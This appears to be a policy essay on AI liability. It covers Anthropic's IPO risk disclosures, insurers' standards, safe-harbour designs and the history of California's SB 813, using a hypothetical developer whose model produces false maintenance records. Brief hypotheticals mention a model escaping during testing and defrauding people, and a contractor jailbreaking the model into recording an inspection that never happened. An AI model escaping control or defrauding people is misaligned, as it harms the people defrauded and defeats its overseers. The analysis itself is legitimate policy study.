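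SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it requires a developer to publish revisions to its framework but does not stop the developer from weakening it. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes a company blog post from two months earlier saying that the law ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic has also called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as best practice develops. Such requirements can be updated as tests improve, but they also make it easier for developers to weaken their commitments together.

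### Has liability or any standard changed safety budgets?

Securities filings are an obvious place to look for direct evidence, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic tells investors there that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

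The State of AI, a news site, points out that Anthropic made these warnings under threat of liability, unlike its earlier public statements about danger. Liability encouraged disclosure here, which counts against the broadest version of Ramakrishnan's argument. But a risk factor is a general warning, and a developer can tell investors that its models might cause a catastrophe without running new tests or revealing the results of old ones. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

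In the filing, Anthropic also warns that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This is evidence that the company sees a conflict between testing and competition, but it doesn't show that a lawsuit or a standard has changed what the company spends on safety. To show that, a researcher would need safety budgets from before and after a change in the law, preferably with a comparison group like the one Frakes used for doctors. Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and experience with other dangerous products, and Kierans and colleagues also rely on other industries, but neither measures an AI developer's safety budget.

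Staff accounts could help answer this question, but the one in The State of AI is about competition. Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. This is one person's impression, and it can't show how Anthropic sets its budget.

Insurers could influence budgets more directly than courts, because they can set conditions before an accident and change them at each renewal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares four documents that could help insurers assess AI companies: ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, a cloud-security scheme called STAR for AI, and AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. AIUC-1 is among the more prescriptive and has controls specifically for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. An insurer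 that required such controls might have made Kestrin test for false maintenance records. The paper discloses a conflict of interest over AIUC-1, so its comparison is not fully independent.

Insurance is less likely to pay for research into the worst risks. Anthropic says in its filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, EconoTimes reports. An insurer has little reason to reward a developer for preventing losses its policy does not cover. The policy's conditions would probably favour measures against frequent, moderate harms, such as false records, over research on whether a model might escape human control.

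A rich developer has more to lose in court. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it could in principle pay for an accident like Kestrin's $20 billion one, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. It could not come close to paying for a harm of several trillion dollars. Ramakrishnan adds that such a harm could make a developer more reckless. Court cases take years, and a company that expects to lose everything has little more to fear from a second accident. While the case is pending, it might race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

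## Can a safe harbour be designed so that it does not protect outdated practice?

Developers can be persuaded to accept outside checks they would otherwise avoid if doing so gives them a safe harbour. But if the conditions come from an outdated standard, a developer has no legal reason to take any precaution that the standard leaves out, however cheap. Lawmakers can add limits that reduce this danger, but most such limits also make the protection less certain, and so less attractive to developers.

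### Presumptions and known hazards

The mildest change is to replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption, so that an injured person can still challenge the certificate. Its effect depends on what that person has to prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on certifying AI models, records that the bill's author agreed to a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The technician in Kestrin's valve accident could have met that test with the published research on false maintenance records, so the presumption would have given Kestrin little protection.

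Texas requires more from the injured person. The Reavis family, whose car seats collapsed, had to show that the federal seat standard was inadequate to protect the public. Courts have experience with such presumptions, but for products whose accidents are much better documented than those of AI. A legislature could instead let the injured person rebut the presumption by proving that a known, feasible test, which the standard did not require, would have revealed the fault. That rule would address lagging standards directly, but it is untested for AI.

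Another design withdraws the immunity if the developer knew of a hazard that the standard did not cover. This would stop a company from claiming immunity after its own engineers had warned it of the hazard, but it would also reward companies for not looking for hazards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this objection to the original SB 813, which protected everyone involved with a certified model except in cases of intentional misconduct. A company using such a model would have had a reason not to examine its dangers, so that nobody could show it had meant to cause harm. Knowledge is also hard to prove, as Michigan patients found when they needed an official finding of fraud to sue a drug company.

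Withdrawing protection when the developer *should* have known removes the reward for ignorance. But a jury would then have to decide what a reasonable developer would have discovered. That is much the same question as in an ordinary negligence case, so the safe harbour would achieve little.

A possible compromise is a public register of hazards. The law could treat a developer as knowing about a hazard once anyone had reported it to the body that issued the certificate. An outside researcher could then end Kestrin's protection from liability for that hazard, whether or not Kestrin had read the research. The register would work only if someone independent of the developers sorted the serious reports from the weak ones.

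### Expiry dates and the state of the art

An expiry date limits how long a certificate can protect outdated practice. If new hazards come to light evenly over time, a three-year certificate protects the developer for an average of 18 months after each discovery. A one-year certificate cuts that to six months. But renewal helps only if the requirements have changed. Texas's reference to the latest version of NIST's profile has the same weakness, because the latest version may itself be out of date.

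A stricter rule would end the standard's legal effect unless its committee reviewed and updated it by a set date. At present, much of the harm from a slow committee falls on people injured by hazards that the standard leaves out. Under this rule, the companies on the committee would lose their protection if they delayed, so they would have a reason to agree on an update. The rule could fail because legislators might extend an expiring safe harbour, just as European legislators postponed duties under the AI Act when its standards were late.

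Lawmakers can also avoid relying on dated documents by protecting only developers that match the current state of the art. German nuclear licensing, Nebraska's product liability law and the EU's code of practice all refer to the state of the art in some way, so lawmakers have more experience with this design than with a register of hazards. Its main drawback is uncertainty, because a developer may learn what the state of the art was only when a court decides after an accident. The law also has to define the state of the art as the best feasible practice, or a court may accept whatever most developers do.

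Even then, an old standard can regain its influence. In a discussion on policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, one reader said that carmakers follow ISO safety standards, hire outside assessors and then claim to have met the state of the art. The reader thought this was a major advantage in Europe, and said that American manufacturers do the same work but still face lawsuits. Although this is one person's account, it fits the German cybersecurity agency's guidance on the state of the art.

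### Limits on the harm covered

A safe harbour can also cover only some kinds of harm, or only harm up to a certain size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour that covers only harm that results when users misuse a model. Ball adds that lawmakers could restrict it further to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the threshold, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption or no protection.

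A limit on the type of harm leads to arguments about definitions. For example, Kestrin might say that the chemical plant misused its model by relying on the records without checking them. A limit on the size of the harm requires someone to measure the damage before a trial, and Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral third party to do it.

The threshold also restores liability for the accidents a developer is least able to pay for. In the cost model, Kestrin would lose its immunity for the $20 billion accident, but if it could pay only $4 billion, it would still spend too little on safety.

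Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped the American nuclear industry's liability for a single accident. It combines the cap with compulsory insurance and a pool funded by reactor owners. Vaccine makers also have liability protection, and a federal programme compensates people injured by vaccines. Ball cites estimates that the programme delivers 85% of its money to victims, compared with about 50% in ordinary injury lawsuits. Lawmakers can therefore limit lawsuits and still compensate victims, but Ball's plan includes no compensation fund.

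### Ball's private governance plan

Ball wrote the plan while a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, though he says the views are his own. He argues that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and often short of money, so he would have private bodies write and enforce the safety standards under government supervision.

A legislature would first create a commission to license these bodies. At the federal level, its members could include the director of NIST and people appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would check that each applicant had the necessary expertise and was independent of the industry, but it would not have broad rulemaking powers.

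Each licensed body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of the bodies or stay out of the scheme. If it joined and met that body's standards, it would be immune from injury claims over users' misuse of its models, and the body would audit it once a year. The developer would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the body could withdraw the immunity if the developer stopped following the standards.

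The plan preserves claims over a developer's own use of its models, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. It would not protect Kestrin in the valve accident if the plant was using the model as intended. If a contractor had skipped the inspection and tricked the model into recording it as done, Kestrin would be immune unless it had been at least grossly negligent. The technician would then have to claim against the contractor, who might have no money.

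Ball defends this result by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because a criminal used its lines. He argues that since intelligence is involved in everything people do, a developer liable for misuse could end up paying for almost any harm.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A power company cannot see what its customers do with electricity, but Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. If the contractor had used a published jailbreak, Kestrin would have been much better placed than the technician to prevent the accident.

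#### Would the private bodies keep up?

Ball's plan addresses one cause of lagging standards by letting a private body add a new test without the agreement of a large committee. Ball also expects these bodies to use AI to write tests and monitor developers. Several bodies would compete, so they could try different methods, and some could specialise, for example in models whose weights anyone can download.

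Competition could also favour the most lenient body. Ball's main safeguard is that the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent body, such as one that ignored a developer's failure to comply. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its immunity. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body, since it could lose its immunity after a careless competitor's accident. Ball also suggests making the bodies' staff sell their shares in developers, keeping people who recently worked for developers off the bodies' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry.

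This safeguard works better against misconduct than against slow updating. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. If one body certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to liability, and the commission would probably not do that just because some tests were two years old. Ball also does not say whether revocation would apply to past accidents. If it did not, people injured before the commission acted would still have no claim against a developer that had been no worse than careless.

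Nobody has tested the whole plan. Ball has pointed to London's Alternative Investment Market, where a company must hire one of several competing approved advisers to list its shares. The market is a precedent for competition between private gatekeepers, but not for giving their clients immunity from injury claims.

### What happened to SB 813

California's SB 813 began with a broader immunity than Ball proposed. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private certifying bodies, and a certificate in force at the time of the injury would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The defence was not limited to misuse and would have applied even if the defendant had been reckless. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

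The original bill tried to prevent outdated certification. A certifying body's designation would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it sooner if new technology made the body's methods obsolete. But the body would have proposed how long each certificate lasted and which changes to a model required a new one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that the attorney general could monitor the bodies closely enough, and warned that competition for clients would encourage them to lower their standards.

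Consumer lawyers objected that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, so the defence in SB 813 would matter most when the standard was inadequate. A coalition of campaign groups pointed out that a developer would have kept its immunity even while the attorney general was trying to revoke the certifying body's designation. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The trade association TechNet wanted California to rely on established bodies such as ISO, which would have brought back the delays the bill was meant to avoid.

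The bill's author replaced the immunity with the presumption of due care and limited it to developers, but the bill stalled in May 2025. That October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned a revised version with a different type of legal protection. By January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the protection among the bill's provisions, and it now called the certifying bodies independent verification organisations. The Senate passed that version 31 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

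A June draft of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for emerging best practice. The commission would have had to review both at least once a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments in August removed the commission and both levels of standards, and BSA, a software trade association, approved of the change.

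Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, along with a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Under the final text, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*). California therefore kept the verification organisations, but their work counts only as evidence, and developers do not have to use them. A state agency must publish the requirements for becoming a verification organisation by 1 January 2028 and then review them "regularly", with no fixed interval.

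It is unclear how many developers will volunteer without immunity. TechNet complained in January that the scheme lacked clear incentives. Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate earns trust, which benefits developers as well as users and regulators.

Fathom has promoted the same idea elsewhere. Ohio's HB 628 comes closest to California's abandoned presumption. It would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for verified AI systems, according to an Ohio Legislature analysis. BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill since its referral to a committee in February 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of verification organisations, due by 1 November 2026, and Fathom says Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a pilot programme. Fathom also supports the federal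 FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law.

#### Who should pay when a bystander is hurt?

Ball has replied to some of the wider objections to safe harbours. In the Hyperdimensional discussion of an earlier idea, to protect companies that followed industry best practices, one reader argued that someone has to bear the loss when a careless developer injures a bystander, and that it should be the developer because it can invest in safety and the bystander cannot. The reader also objected to letting companies with a financial interest decide conclusively what counts as due care, but thought a scheme with public oversight looked much better.

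Ball answered that safety advocates focus too much on harm to third parties, that randomly chosen judges and juries should not settle technical questions, and that there is serious doubt about whether lawsuits make companies more careful. The last point weakens his own plan, because if the threat of lawsuits has little effect on companies, immunity gives them little reason to accept outside checks. Frakes's study of doctors also suggests that legal standards can change behaviour substantially, at least in medicine.

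### Strict liability instead of a safe harbour

The opposite approach is to leave standards as evidence and make developers liable for more of the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil's January 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would then be strictly liable for the resulting harm, so meeting an old standard would not be a defence. Weil also wants lawmakers to require liability insurance.

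Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of disasters that cost more than a developer can pay. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have caused a much larger, uninsurable disaster. Suppose that for every disaster costing $20 billion, Kestrin's model is likely to cause 1,000 smaller accidents costing $1 million each. If Kestrin could pay only $4 billion of the disaster's cost, $16 billion would remain unpaid. Courts could collect that amount in advance by adding $16 million to the damages for each smaller accident. Kestrin would then have a strong reason to fix the fault after the first few accidents, or before any had happened.

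The calculation requires a court to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never occurred. It also conflicts with existing law. Weil would have to persuade courts to award punitive damages even when the developer had not been malicious or reckless. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is 16 to 1. Punitive damages would also do nothing about a disaster that came without smaller accidents first.

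Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives a developer even more reason not to investigate what its models have done. Ball worries about the cost and unpredictability of lawsuits. He notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even local governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get any. He also expects injured people to sue the richest company involved, which will often be the frontier developer, even when another company was more at fault.

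Fathom wants to combine the two approaches by having experts constantly update the standard of care while injured people keep their right to go to court. California's final law is closer to this than Ball's plan is, but Fathom still has to show that developers will join without immunity.

### One hazard under three designs

Suppose a licensed body certifies Kestrin's model on 1 February 2027. On 10 May a preprint describes the false maintenance records and a cheap test for them. One competitor adopts the test in September, but Kestrin never runs it. The table shows who would probably bear the technician's losses if she were injured five weeks or ten months after the preprint appeared. It assumes that each design covers all injury claims. If Kestrin loses its protection, the technician still has to prove negligence.

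| Design | Injury on 14 June 2027 | Injury on 14 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of due care that contrary evidence can overcome | The technician, because a jury may think five weeks too short to act on one preprint | Kestrin, because the test was cheap and a competitor had been using it for six months |
| Immunity unless Kestrin knew of the hazard | The technician, even if she can prove that Kestrin had read the preprint, for the same reason | Kestrin if she can prove that it knew; otherwise the technician |
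| Immunity while a one-year certificate is in force | The technician | The technician if the body renewed the certificate in February without requiring the test; Kestrin if the certificate had lapsed |

The designs also give Kestrin different incentives to act before the later accident. The presumption encourages it to adopt the test soon after the preprint appears, because its legal risk grows as the evidence spreads. The rule about known hazards encourages it to act only if it expects someone to prove what it knew, and may discourage its staff from reading new research. With a one-year certificate, Kestrin can wait until February without legal risk, and longer if it finds a body that will renew the certificate without the test.
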